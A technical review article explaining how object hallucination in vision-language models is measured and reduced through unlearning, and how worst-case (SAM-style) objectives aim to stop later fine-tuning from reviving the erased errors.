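# Worst-case robust unlearning of hallucinated content in multimodal models

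## Object hallucination, unlearning and the return of erased errors

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Its description of a photograph can include things the photograph does not contain, an error called object hallucination. Developers can reduce this error through unlearning, which means training the finished model a little further so that the false mentions become unlikely while its other behavior stays much the same. However, later fine-tuning (further training for a new purpose) may bring the errors back. Worst-case robust unlearning aims to prevent this. Developers compute the small change to the model's weights (the numbers set in training) that would do most to revive the errors, then train the model to keep the errors unlikely even after such a change.

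### From image to caption

Most openly published multimodal models have three main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors that represent patches of the picture. Mapping layers, in the simplest case a single matrix, convert these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, write these two steps as E = V(I) and H = W·E, where I is the image, V the encoder and W the mapping. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's prompt, and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, an output head turns the language model's last internal vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each token therefore depends on the image and on all the tokens before it.

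*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually train these models. They first train the vision encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then align the two on pairs of images and captions, and finally fine-tune the combined model on questions and instructions about images. The language model has therefore already learned strong statistical associations between words before it receives its first image.

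Those expectations are a large part of the problem. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning model described a plate of food as having broccoli and a fork, though there was no fork. A classifier that used only the image proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model that used only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Some errors were plain misrecognition, but the models that hallucinated more tended to make the errors a language model would make. These were small networks that predate today's large language models. Five years later, Li, Du and colleagues found the same pattern in four larger systems. In photographs with a dining table, on average 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables in MSCOCO, a collection of annotated photographs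 that underlies much of the training data. If the errors were spread evenly across the 80 kinds of object MSCOCO labels, those ten would account for about an eighth of them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues blacked out one object in each of 500 training images and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model common in this research, whether the object was there. It correctly answered "no" only 49% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors reached 94.9% accuracy at the last layer, compared with 80.8% for the model's generated answers. The researchers attributed the errors to the output head, which also gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop" when the picture contained a remote control. The evidence for the accuracy gap seems stronger than the evidence that the output head causes it, because a separate classifier can extract information that the rest of the model has no way of using.

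Newer evidence supports this. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) reports that in 5,000 captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, hallucinated words depended significantly less on the image than truthful ones. False objects also tend to come late in a caption. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect them by word position alone. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a randomly chosen hallucinated object appeared later than a randomly chosen real one about 83% of the time. One possible explanation is that objects already in the caption make the model more likely to mention others that are not in the image.

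### Counting the errors

The standard score for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. A program lists the objects a caption mentions, merges synonyms ("player" becomes "person") and compares the list with MSCOCO's annotations of the image. Suppose a model writes, "A woman sits at a dining table with a laptop, a mouse and a cup." The caption mentions five objects, but the photograph has no mouse.

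- **CHAIR-I** is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated: 1/5, or 20%, for this caption.
- **CHAIR-S** is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. This caption counts as hallucinated, however good the rest of it is.

If a second caption mentions three objects and all three are present, CHAIR-I over the pair is 1/8, or 12.5%, and CHAIR-S is 50%. Lower is better for both. The formulas have not changed since 2018, but the captions are now longer. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies the formulas to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, which give a model far more chances to mention an object that isn't there.

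POPE, from Li, Du and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions instead of captions. Half of the questions, such as "Is there a mouse in the image?", are about objects that are present and half are about absent ones. The test draws the absent objects at random, or picks the most frequent in the dataset ("popular"), or those that most often occur with the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). A mouse would be a natural adversarial choice for a picture of a laptop. Results are usually reported as an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of "yes" answers that are right and R is the share of present objects that get a "yes". Higher is better, but a model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 model, answered "yes" to nearly all the random questions and scored almost exactly that. Both tests also rely on MSCOCO's annotations, which contain mistakes, and model rankings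 on POPE shifted when *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) corrected the labels.

Most models now give few false positives on POPE's simple questions, according to *DASH* (2025). For captions, however, the figures that Chen and colleagues give for random guessing imply that about 25% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 21% for the newer Qwen3VL-8B and 15% for Gemma-4-E4B. Yet *HIME* (2026) lists a CHAIR-I of only 4.6% for what appears to be the same Qwen model without modification. Set-ups differ, and the wording of the prompt alone can change the results greatly. In the 2023 study by Li, Du and colleagues, the original LLaVA's CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption".

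Human checking gives more consistent results, though it covers a broader range of errors. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), annotators counted wrong colours, numbers and positions as well as absent objects. They found errors in 6.5% of the caption sentences from GPT-5 and 26.6% of those from ShareGPT, an older captioning model. Object hallucination has become rarer in good models, but they still make such errors on harder tasks. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on several images at once, reports 63.1% accuracy for GPT-5, since superseded, and an average of 36.1% over 29 models.

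### Unlearning a tendency

Unlearning originally targeted particular training data, such as someone's private records, rather than hallucinated content. The ideal result in that case is clearly the model that developers would have got by training without those data. In a small enough experiment, they can train that model and compare it with the unlearned one.

No such model exists for hallucinations. The imaginary mouse can come from thousands of correct captions in which a laptop and a mouse appear together, rather than from any false document. A model trained without those captions would have learned less about desks and might well hallucinate something else. Researchers can only count the errors before and after unlearning and check for damage to the model's other abilities.

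The target also depends on the image. "Mouse" must become unlikely for a photograph of a laptop without a mouse but stay likely for one that shows a mouse beside the laptop, so deleting the concept would be a failure. Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore train against clauses with false mentions and reinforce correct ones in *EFUF*, which they describe as the first work to apply unlearning to multimodal models.

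The basic quantity is the ordinary training loss on a piece of text, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the image and the words before it. Normal training lowers this loss and makes the text likelier. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, raises it on the unwanted text. Since optimisers usually minimise, researchers reverse the sign and call the result the forget loss:

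forget loss = −(training loss on unwanted text) = average of log p

If the model gives "mouse" a probability of 0.5, that token's forget loss is −0.69. At a probability of 0.01, it is −4.6. A low forget loss means the model is unlikely to produce the unwanted text.

This loss has no floor, so training can keep pushing it down long after the error has become rare. Xing and colleagues point to earlier work with text-only models in which unlearning on its own left the model unable to write coherent sentences. The counterweight is a retain loss, the ordinary training loss on text whose quality the developers want to keep. Together they give

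total loss = retain loss + λ × forget loss

where λ sets how hard to push against the errors.

Two alternatives to unlearning are preference training and decoding-time correction. Preference training shows the model pairs of better and worse answers and makes the better ones likelier. It requires those pairs, often from human annotators, and usually more computing power. Decoding-time correction leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model generates text, for instance by comparing its predictions for the real image with those for a distorted one, or has another system revise the finished answer. This adds computation to every answer, but later fine-tuning cannot overwrite a correction that sits outside the weights, although the correction may work less well on the changed model. Unlearning needs no pairs and adds no computation when the model answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared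 the approaches on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which hallucinated in 46.7% of its responses. The rate was 47.4% with VCD and 45.1% with OPERA, both decoding methods; 39.9% with HA-DPO and 48.1% with POVID, both preference methods; and 34.7% with their own unlearning method, which changes only the output head. This comparison was run by the winning method's developers on an old model. On the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B, the same unlearning method lowered the rate only from 15.4% to 15.2%.

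### How erased errors return

Relearning is the return of erased behaviour through later fine-tuning, whether deliberate or incidental. Deliberate relearning matters most when the erased material is dangerous or private and an attacker wants it. An attacker seems unlikely to want hallucinations back, so the more realistic concern is that fine-tuning during routine maintenance will restore them by accident.

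Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, argue that developers often fine-tune released models for specialised tasks, and that the new data inevitably overlap with the old. They do not measure the overlap, but the mechanism is plausible. New captions will again mention laptops and mice together, correctly, and so strengthen the association that caused the error. The new data may also contain the same errors, since Saito and colleagues note that developers often train on captions written by other models, and that these captions frequently contain hallucinations. The new training normally has no forget loss to counteract any rise in the likelihood of false mentions. It may also have little to undo, since unlearning in the experiments by Fang and colleagues was one pass over about 30,000 examples that changed only the mapping layers.

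Many such updates use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It freezes each selected weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Li, Zhou and colleagues count 0.02 billion trainable parameters with LoRA and 6.7 billion with full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore trains about 0.3% as many parameters, but this does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

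Fang and colleagues, whose method SARE adds a worst-case weight change to EFUF's training, tested how well ordinary EFUF survives later fine-tuning. EFUF had lowered LLaVA-v1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 49.4% to 41.8%. After standard LoRA fine-tuning on about 10,000 samples from the model's original training data, the rate rose to 48.2%. The fine-tuning thus cancelled 6.4 of the 7.6 points of reduction, a rebound of 84%. When people checked 100 captions, the rebound was only one sixth, with hallucinated captions falling from 42% to 24% after unlearning and rising to 27% after LoRA. Because the model had already trained on the fine-tuning data, the test is closer to repeating earlier training than to adapting the model to new material, such as a hospital's scans or a shop's catalogue, which could revive the errors less, or differently.

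## Selecting hallucinated text and training against it

Fang and colleagues build on EFUF, the 2024 method that lost most of its CHAIR-S gain in that test. They reuse its three losses and its data pipeline with the same thresholds. The pipeline sorts a model's own captions into text to discourage and text to keep, without human labels.

### Finding false mentions without human labels

The model first captions photographs from MSCOCO, and a separate language model, LLaMA-2-70b, lists the objects in each caption. The pipeline then has to work out which of these objects the photograph really shows. MSCOCO's annotations could settle this for 80 kinds of object, but Xing and colleagues keep them for testing and use CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Most objects fill only part of a photograph, so the pipeline slides a window across it, scores the object's name against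 each window and keeps the highest score:

S(o) = max over windows w of CLIP(o, w)

To check that this score separates real objects from imaginary ones, Xing and colleagues annotated 200 captions from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA by hand. For MiniGPT-4, real objects scored 28.3 on average and imaginary ones 25.4. For LLaVA, the averages were 28.6 and 26.1. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap, so a single cut-off would mislabel many objects. The pipeline therefore treats an object as present if it scores above 32 and as hallucinated if it scores below 23. It does not use the objects in between to select clauses.

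Of the annotated objects that scored above 32, 0.6% were not in the picture for MiniGPT-4 and 1.6% for LLaVA. Of those that scored below 23, 2.3% and 1.7% respectively were in the picture. These error rates are low, but Xing and colleagues measured them on the same captions they used to choose the thresholds. They also trained two other models, whose captions may be harder to label.

The pipeline produces clean labels but reduces coverage. All four averages lie between 23 and 32, so it probably skips most objects, including most of the hallucinated ones. It catches the mistakes that CLIP detects most easily. A hallucinated mouse might well get a middling score from a window that shows a desk and a laptop, and then it would never become a training example. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own work, where the filter concentrates on known error patterns and may miss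 errors that appear only with unusual prompts.

### One caption in the pipeline

Xing and colleagues show a LLaVA-style caption of an Air France plane in a cloudy sky. It describes the airplane, sky and clouds correctly but adds "The airplane's landing gear is down", although the photograph shows no landing gear. They give no scores for this caption, so suppose CLIP gives "airplane" 34, "clouds" 29, "sky" 28 and "landing gear" 21.

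The pipeline then uses the false clause as a negative example, with the prompt and the earlier part of the caption as context. It drops everything after the clause (here, a guess about whether the plane is landing or taking off). The opening sentence becomes a positive example because the airplane scored high. The whole caption may also serve as an example of fluent text if its objects' average score is above 27.5, and here the average is 28.

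A clause in this scheme is the text between two punctuation marks. Unlearning the whole caption would also make the correct description of the plane less likely. Unlearning only the words "landing gear" might be too narrow because, as Li, Zhou and colleagues point out, lead-in phrases such as "the room also contains a" help to elicit an imaginary object. Training therefore penalises only the clause, given this image and the caption text before it. That earlier text is included as input because the probability of each word depends on it.

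The sorting can also mark the same false text both for removal and for keeping. The landing-gear clause mentions the airplane too, so a literal reading of the rules could also place it among the positive examples. The full caption, including the false clause, has passed as fluent text to be kept. Xing and colleagues do not report how often either happens.

### The three losses

Training draws on all three sets at once. Let L_ft be the ordinary training loss on the selected text. Then

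L_neg = −L_ft, on clauses with a hallucinated object

L_pos = L_ft, on clauses with an object that is present

L_sent = L_ft, on whole captions

L = L_pos + λ1·L_neg + λ2·L_sent

L_neg is the forget loss, and the other two terms make up the retain loss. Xing and colleagues set λ1 to 0.3 and λ2 to 0.2. A false clause then adds −0.21 to the total if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.5, and −0.69 if the probability is 0.1. If a false clause is in both the positive and the negative set, the two terms add up to L_ft − 0.3·L_ft, or 0.7·L_ft. Training then makes the clause more likely overall if it draws the clause equally often from each set.

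On validation images, raising λ1 from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.4 lowered ShareGPT4V's CHAIR-S from 46.3% to 36.9% and then 21.0%. At 0.4, the model had begun to lose its ability to write long, informative sentences, even though this setting gave the best CHAIR-S and the highest BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with human captions. CHAIR and BLEU can both improve as a model's writing gets worse, so the tests also need some measure of fluency.

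### Results on four models

Xing and colleagues trained four open models and held back 3,200 images for validation and testing. Human reviewers checked 100 captions per model.

| Model | CHAIR-S, before → after | Captions with hallucinations (human check) | POPE F1 | Perplexity as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.9% → 38.9% | 69% → 45% | 81.0 → 82.3 | 0.134 → 0.121 |
| LLaVA | 52.8% → 41.9% | 42% → 24% | 85.3 → 85.9 | 0.139 → 0.129 |
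| mPLUG-Owl | 71.1% → 40.5% | 60% → 46% | 88.5 → 90.7 | 0.129 → 0.139 |
| ShareGPT4V | 46.8% → 36.9% | 31% → 14% | 87.8 → 88.1 | 0.157 → 0.159 |

Every model improved on all three hallucination measures. CHAIR-S fell by about 15 points on average, but much of that came from mPLUG-Owl, and it fell by 7 to 11 points for the other three models. POPE scores hardly changed, perhaps because training on captions does little to improve answers to yes-or-no questions.

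Fang and colleagues later reran EFUF and found similar reductions in CHAIR-S. But in their rerun, mPLUG-Owl's POPE score fell from 85.6 to 83.8, whereas Xing and colleagues had reported a rise. The human-checked rates for LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl are the same to the decimal in both papers. Fang and colleagues probably carried these over, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to another language model, in this case GPT-2, and fluent text usually scores low. It is the exponential of the average −log p, so it can't be less than 1, yet all the printed values are. Xing and colleagues name GPT-2 in their appendix but give no scale. Fang and colleagues state the standard formula and still print values near 0.1. Both groups may have divided their values by 100, since a perplexity of about 13 would be unremarkable for a plain caption, but this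 is a guess. Only comparisons within one table seem safe.

### What each loss contributes

Xing and colleagues took the method apart on MiniGPT-4.

| Training | CHAIR-S | Human check | Perplexity as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 69% | 0.134 |
| Unlearning of whole captions | 42.4% | 56% | 0.120 |
| Clause losses only (L_pos and L_neg) | 36.1% | 39% | 0.170 |
| Sentence loss only (L_sent) | 44.1% | 58% | 0.120 |
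| Full EFUF | 38.9% | 45% | 0.121 |

Working with clauses clearly beats working with whole captions. Without the sentence loss, hallucination falls furthest, but perplexity jumps, and on reading the captions Xing and colleagues often found fragments and incoherent sentences. The full method gives back a little of the reduction in exchange for readable text. (The six-point difference in the human check could be chance, with only 100 captions per row.)

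The sentence loss also does more than protect fluency. Used alone, without unlearning, it cut the human-checked hallucination rate by 11 points, compared with 24 for the full method. Some of EFUF's benefit may therefore come from ordinary training on the model's better captions. However, CHAIR-I rose from 23.2% to 29.8% in the same run.

A similar experiment by Fang and colleagues on LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave nearly the opposite result. The clause losses alone lowered CHAIR-S only from 49.4% to 46.1%, while the sentence loss alone lowered it to 37.8%. But the sentence loss also reduced POPE from 85.3 to 70.0, and the human-checked rate barely changed, from 42% to 40%. Fang and colleagues think the model had started to write safe, generic captions that relied less on the image. The balance between the losses seems to depend on the model, and a fall in CHAIR-S alone is weak evidence that a model describes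 images more accurately.

### Preference training and cost

Xing and colleagues also compared EFUF on LLaVA with three published preference-trained models. LLaVA-RLHF, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback, had a CHAIR-S of 60.2%, worse than the untreated model's 52.8%. HA-DPO scored 52.3%. POVID scored slightly better than EFUF (41.3% against 41.9%), but its captions were less informative (86.8 against 93.5, as judged by GPT-4). EFUF did best in the human check, with hallucinations in 24% of captions, compared with 28% for HA-DPO and 29% for POVID.

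I would not read much into the order, because these were finished models trained on different data. In the later comparison by Li, Zhou and colleagues, HA-DPO did much better than POVID.

EFUF had little effect on other abilities. LLaVA's score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, fell from 1491 to 1468, and its scores on three other tests changed by half a point or less. Xing and colleagues also claim that EFUF adds to the benefit of earlier treatments, but the evidence is weak. EFUF lowered LLaVA-RLHF's CHAIR-S only from 60.2% to 59.7%.

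The strongest argument for EFUF is that it trains quickly and needs no human annotation. Training MiniGPT-4 with it took 3 hours on one A100 GPU. Xing and colleagues give comparable figures of about 20 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning from human feedback, 8 to 16 for direct preference optimisation (a simpler way to learn from pairs of answers) and 10 for contrastive training. They put the cost of annotating a typical set of 10,000 examples at over $3,000. However, EFUF's 3 hours exclude the time spent on captioning, CLIP scoring and running a 70-billion-parameter model on every caption.

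### Changing only the output layer

EFUF changes the mapping layers between the vision encoder and the language model. Li, Zhou and colleagues traced hallucination to the output head, and their method, Obliviate, trains only that head, which holds about 2% of the parameters.

Obliviate does not need CLIP. The model recaptions images from its own training data, and a program compares the objects in the new caption with those in the original. In one example, the new caption wrongly adds a chair, a dining table and a clock to a bedroom. The clauses to unlearn are ", there is a chair", ", and a dining table" and "The room also contains a clock". Correct objects mark clause boundaries, as commas and full stops do, so a true mention doesn't end up inside a false clause. This removes the conflict in the landing-gear example. The pipeline takes only the first clause in which each false object appears,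 to avoid penalising the object repeatedly.

The objective has the same form as EFUF's, with one retain term instead of two:

minimise L_AR + α·L_DB, over the output head's weights only

L_DB is the sum of log p over the false clauses, and L_AR is the ordinary training loss on correct answers from the original training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 captions with hallucinations and 36,000 other examples for LLaVA-1.5, and 2,000 such captions and 8,000 other examples for the newer models.

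On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 44.7% to 33.0%, about as much as on the 7B version. Newer models improved far less. LLaVA-NeXT-7B went from 17.7% to 16.3% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 15.7% to 15.3%. A likely reason is that the newer models make fewer errors of the kind this method can correct. Their smaller training sets are unlikely to be the main reason, because 2,000 captions were enough to lower LLaVA-1.5-7B's share from 46.7% to 38.0%, nearly three quarters of the eventual improvement.

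Results on the black-out test were more mixed. After unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's correct "no" answers for covered objects rose from 49.0% to 84.2%, but other figures from Li, Zhou and colleagues imply that its correct "yes" answers for visible objects fell from 95.4% to about 82%. Overall accuracy still improved, though part of the change comes from the model saying "no" more often whether or not the object is visible.

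Restricting the update seems to help. On the same test, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's F1 score rose from 81.9 to 83.4 with Obliviate, but fell to 80.4 when training changed all the weights and to 77.6 with LoRA. Obliviate also took 10 GPU-hours instead of 26 and used roughly half as much memory as LoRA, since it computes gradients only at the last layer. The comparison did not include the mapping layers, so it doesn't show whether EFUF would do better at the output head.

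### Changing the vision encoder

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents HFRU, a method that targets the vision encoder to remove whole concepts, such as dogs or a particular person's face, rather than hallucinated text. Unlearning a concept can itself cause hallucination. For example, a model trained not to say "dog" might confidently call the animal a rabbit. Jia and colleagues argue that most existing methods adjust the language model, which learns to avoid a word while the vision encoder still recognises the object.

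HFRU therefore trains the encoder in two stages. The first stage replaces "dog" with another animal in the model's captions of dog pictures and trains on the altered text, which breaks the link between the picture and the word. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes five answers per image and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In the animal experiment, each forbidden word subtracts 0.3 points from the reward, and a broader term such as "animal" adds 0.5. On pictures of things the model should still recognise, an answer gets one point if it contains the right word.

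In tests on photographs, cartoons and paintings, Qwen2.5-VL-3B avoided the forbidden words in 99.3% of its descriptions of dogs and elephants and still named the other subjects 99.5% of the time. It named a wrong animal in 0.25% of cases. Plain gradient ascent suppressed the words completely under the original prompt, but only 17.5% of the time when the prompt asked for a detailed caption. It also stopped the model from naming most of the subjects it was supposed to keep naming.

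The evidence that tuning the language model causes the false names is weaker. Six of the comparison methods came from work on text-only models, and Jia and colleagues let them change both the vision and the language parts. These methods gave wrong names in at most 0.75% of cases on animals, but in anywhere from 0% to 100% on faces. HFRU without the bonus for broader terms, still confined to the encoder, named the wrong animal in 27% of cases and the wrong person in 99.7%. The bonus therefore seems to matter more than which part of the model is trained. For faces on Qwen3-VL-4B, Jia and colleagues had to train the whole model in the first stage to teach it to say that it couldn't identify someone.

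Which weights are trained appears to affect how deep the forgetting goes. When all the weights were trained with the same two stages, the model did much worse on direct questions such as whether a picture contains a dog. HFRU also takes a lot of compute compared with EFUF, with the second stage of the animal experiment taking about 12 hours on four A800 GPUs. "Hallucination-free" has a narrow meaning here. The automatic judge checks for a single, confident wrong name, so a caption with the right kind of animal and an imaginary ball would pass.

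EFUF has no equivalent of the bonus. It lowers the probability of a false clause without specifying a replacement, so other text becomes more likely. In a case study by Xing and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 described a room full of people at laptops and invented large windows and bookshelves. After EFUF, the caption omitted the windows and bookshelves but added paintings on the walls and rugs on the floor. Xing and colleagues count this as a success and do not say whether the paintings and rugs are in the photograph.

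## The min-max objective and its one-step solution

EFUF and Obliviate lower the forget loss at a single setting of the weights, without accounting for the nearby settings that later fine-tuning moves them to. A model could therefore reach a very low forget loss that rises again after a small change to the weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building simulated fine-tuning into the training objective. Its models handle only text, and the material they erase is hazardous biology, news articles and Harry Potter books rather than hallucinations. However, the derivation does not depend on the kind of data, and Fang and colleagues, a different group, later adopted it for SARE.

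### Relearning as a search for a weight change

Let θ stand for the model's weights, ℓ_f for the forget loss and ℓ_r for the retain loss. Ordinary unlearning solves

minimise over θ: ℓ_f(θ) + λ·ℓ_r(θ)

The trade-off is the same as in EFUF, except that λ multiplies the retain loss instead of the forget loss. A larger λ protects more of the model's other abilities but weakens forgetting.

Suppose this training ends at weights θ_u. A relearner then fine-tunes the model, which adds a change δ to the weights, with one entry for each weight. Fan and colleagues write the relearner's problem as

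minimise over δ: ℓ_relearn(θ_u + δ)

where ℓ_relearn is a loss on a small sample of the erased material. (In their tests, one pass over 40 such examples undid most of the ordinary unlearning.) This could be the ordinary training loss on the sample or the negative of the forget loss. With gradient ascent the two are identical. With other forget losses they can differ, and the derivation needs the assumption that

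ℓ_relearn = −ℓ_f

Minimising −ℓ_f is the same as maximising ℓ_f, so the developer and the relearner now push the same quantity in opposite directions.

The relearner also needs a limit. Without one, θ_u + δ could be any set of weights at all, including those of the original model. The highest forget loss within reach would then be the same wherever the developer's training ended, and the developer would have nothing to optimise. Fan and colleagues therefore require that the length of the change, ‖δ‖, is no more than a perturbation radius ρ. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Putting the two problems together gives

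minimise over θ: [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ)] + λ·ℓ_r(θ)

The developer chooses θ knowing that the relearner will respond with the most damaging δ. A good solution keeps the unwanted text unlikely everywhere within a distance ρ of the final weights.

A higher forget loss means the hallucination is more likely. The gradient ∇ℓ_f gives the rate at which this loss changes as each weight increases, so moving the weights along +∇ℓ_f makes the hallucination more likely, and moving them along −∇ℓ_f makes it less likely. The inner search raises the forget loss, while training lowers it.

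*SAUL* (2026), a later unlearning method, uses the opposite sign convention. Its forget loss is high when the model has forgotten, so the inner problem is a minimization and training raises that minimum. The forget side of the problem is otherwise the same.

### Origins in adversarial training and SAM

The min-max form comes from work on image classifiers, which can make gross errors after tiny changes to an image's pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on the worst such changes they could find:

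minimise over θ: average over images x of [maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where L is the training loss and y the correct label. Here δ changes the image and leaves the weights alone. A classifier of handwritten digits that was 99.2% accurate on normal images got only 6.4% right when each image had been altered by a single gradient step. After adversarial training, as this approach is known, a network of the same kind stayed above 89% against the strongest attacks in their tests.

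Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) moved the perturbation to the weights in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Their method, SAM, minimises the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. They define sharpness as the gap between that loss and the loss at the current weights. A model in a flat region, where the gap is small, seemed more likely to do well on new examples. In one test, SAM lowered an image classifier's error rate from 2.2% to 1.6%.

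Fan and colleagues apply SAM only to the forget loss, and they use it to resist relearning rather than to improve performance on new examples. Foret and colleagues justify SAM partly with a mathematical bound on the loss for new examples. That bound does not cover later fine-tuning, so the case for using SAM against relearning must rest on the min-max argument and experiments.

### Solving the inner problem in one step

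Finding the exact worst δ would mean searching a space with as many dimensions as the model has trainable weights, and repeating the search at every training step. SAM replaces the search with a linear approximation. For a small δ,

ℓ_f(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + δ·∇ℓ_f(θ)

The first term on the right does not depend on δ. The second is a dot product, which equals the length of δ times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as the gradient and has the full permitted length:

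δ* = ρ·∇ℓ_f(θ) / ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

The formula has no value where the gradient is exactly zero. Everywhere else δ* has length ρ, however small the gradient is.

The same reasoning gives the one-step attack on the digit classifier, but with a different measure of size. If the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel instead of the total length, the best move under the linear approximation changes every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. Foret and colleagues tried several measures of size for SAM and found that ordinary length usually worked best.

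Putting δ* back into the approximation gives the dot product of the gradient with itself, divided by the gradient's length, which is simply that length. So

ℓ_f(θ + δ*) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + ρ·‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

To a first approximation, the min-max objective is the original forget loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. Training therefore lowers the forget loss and favours weights near which that loss changes slowly.

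The penalty alone does not measure forgetting. For gradient ascent on a single token, the forget loss is log p, where p is the token's probability. Its slope with respect to the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p, which is 0.99 when the probability is 0.01 but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. A model that is almost certain to produce the false word can therefore also lie in a flat region, and the forget loss itself must move it away. The conflict between the penalty and the forget loss is milder with negative preference optimisation (NPO), the forget loss that Fan and colleagues mainly use, because its gradient fades as the unwanted text becomes unlikely.

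### Where second derivatives enter

To minimise the penalised loss by gradient descent, a program needs the gradient of ‖∇ℓ_f‖, that is, how the length of the gradient changes as the weights change. This involves second derivatives. Write g for ∇ℓ_f, v for its direction g/‖g‖, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of ℓ_f. Since ‖g‖ is the square root of g·g, the chain rule gives

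∇‖g‖ = (1 / (2‖g‖))·2Hg = Hv

and the full gradient of the penalised loss is

g + ρ·Hv

The Hessian, H, has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. But direct minimisation needs only the product Hv, which standard software can compute without building H, as Foret and colleagues point out. Fang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call direct minimisation computationally prohibitive because it requires this matrix. Foret and colleagues dropped the terms involving H to save more time. When they kept these terms in an initial experiment, the results got worse, which they found surprising and did not explain.

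The shortcut is to take an ordinary gradient at the perturbed weights. Applying the linear approximation to the gradient instead of the loss gives

∇ℓ_f(θ + δ*) ≈ g + H·δ* = g + ρ·Hv

The penalised loss requires this expression, so a gradient computed at θ + δ* already includes the effect of curvature, and the program never has to calculate a second derivative.

SAM's shortcut treats the perturbation δ* as fixed, although it depends on θ. An exact derivative of ℓ_f(θ + δ*) would include a term for how δ* changes with θ. Since δ* always has length ρ, it can only turn, and a slight turn away from the steepest direction hardly affects the loss. The omitted term shrinks with the square of ρ, so the error is small when ρ is small.

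If δ* were the exact worst change, there would usually be nothing to omit. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which guarantees for smooth functions that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Their networks were not perfectly smooth and their maxima were approximate, but the adversarial loss still fell consistently during training.

In the algorithm that Fan and colleagues give, one training step goes as follows:

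1. Take an example from the forget set and compute ∇ℓ_f at the current weights θ.
2. Rescale this gradient to length ρ, which gives δ*.
3. Compute ∇ℓ_f again for the same example, this time at θ + δ*.
4. Take an example from the retain set and compute ∇ℓ_r at θ.
5. Go back to θ and replace it with θ − η·[∇ℓ_f(θ + δ*) + λ·∇ℓ_r(θ)], where η is the learning rate.

The perturbation never becomes part of the model. Each training step computes three gradients instead of two, which is about 50% more computation if the examples are of similar length. Because steps 1 and 3 use the same example, δ* estimates the worst change for that example, not for the whole forget set.

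### A worked example

A loss with only two weights, x and y, shows what the perturbed gradient does:

ℓ_f = ½(100x² + y²)

This loss is 100 times more sharply curved along x than along y. Let the current weights be (0.1, 1) and let ρ be 0.05. The gradient is (100x, y), or (10, 1), and its length is √101, about 10.05. The perturbation is therefore

δ* = 0.05 × (10, 1) / 10.05 ≈ (0.0498, 0.0050)

| | Current weights | Perturbed weights |
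|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1498, 1.0050) |
| Forget loss | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Gradient | (10, 1) | (14.98, 1.005) |

The penalty formula gives a loss of 1 + 0.05 × 10.05, or about 1.50. The actual loss is higher, at 1.63, because the slope increases along the step, while the linear approximation is based on a constant slope. The step's direction is still nearly optimal, since the highest loss anywhere within the radius is also 1.63 to two decimals.

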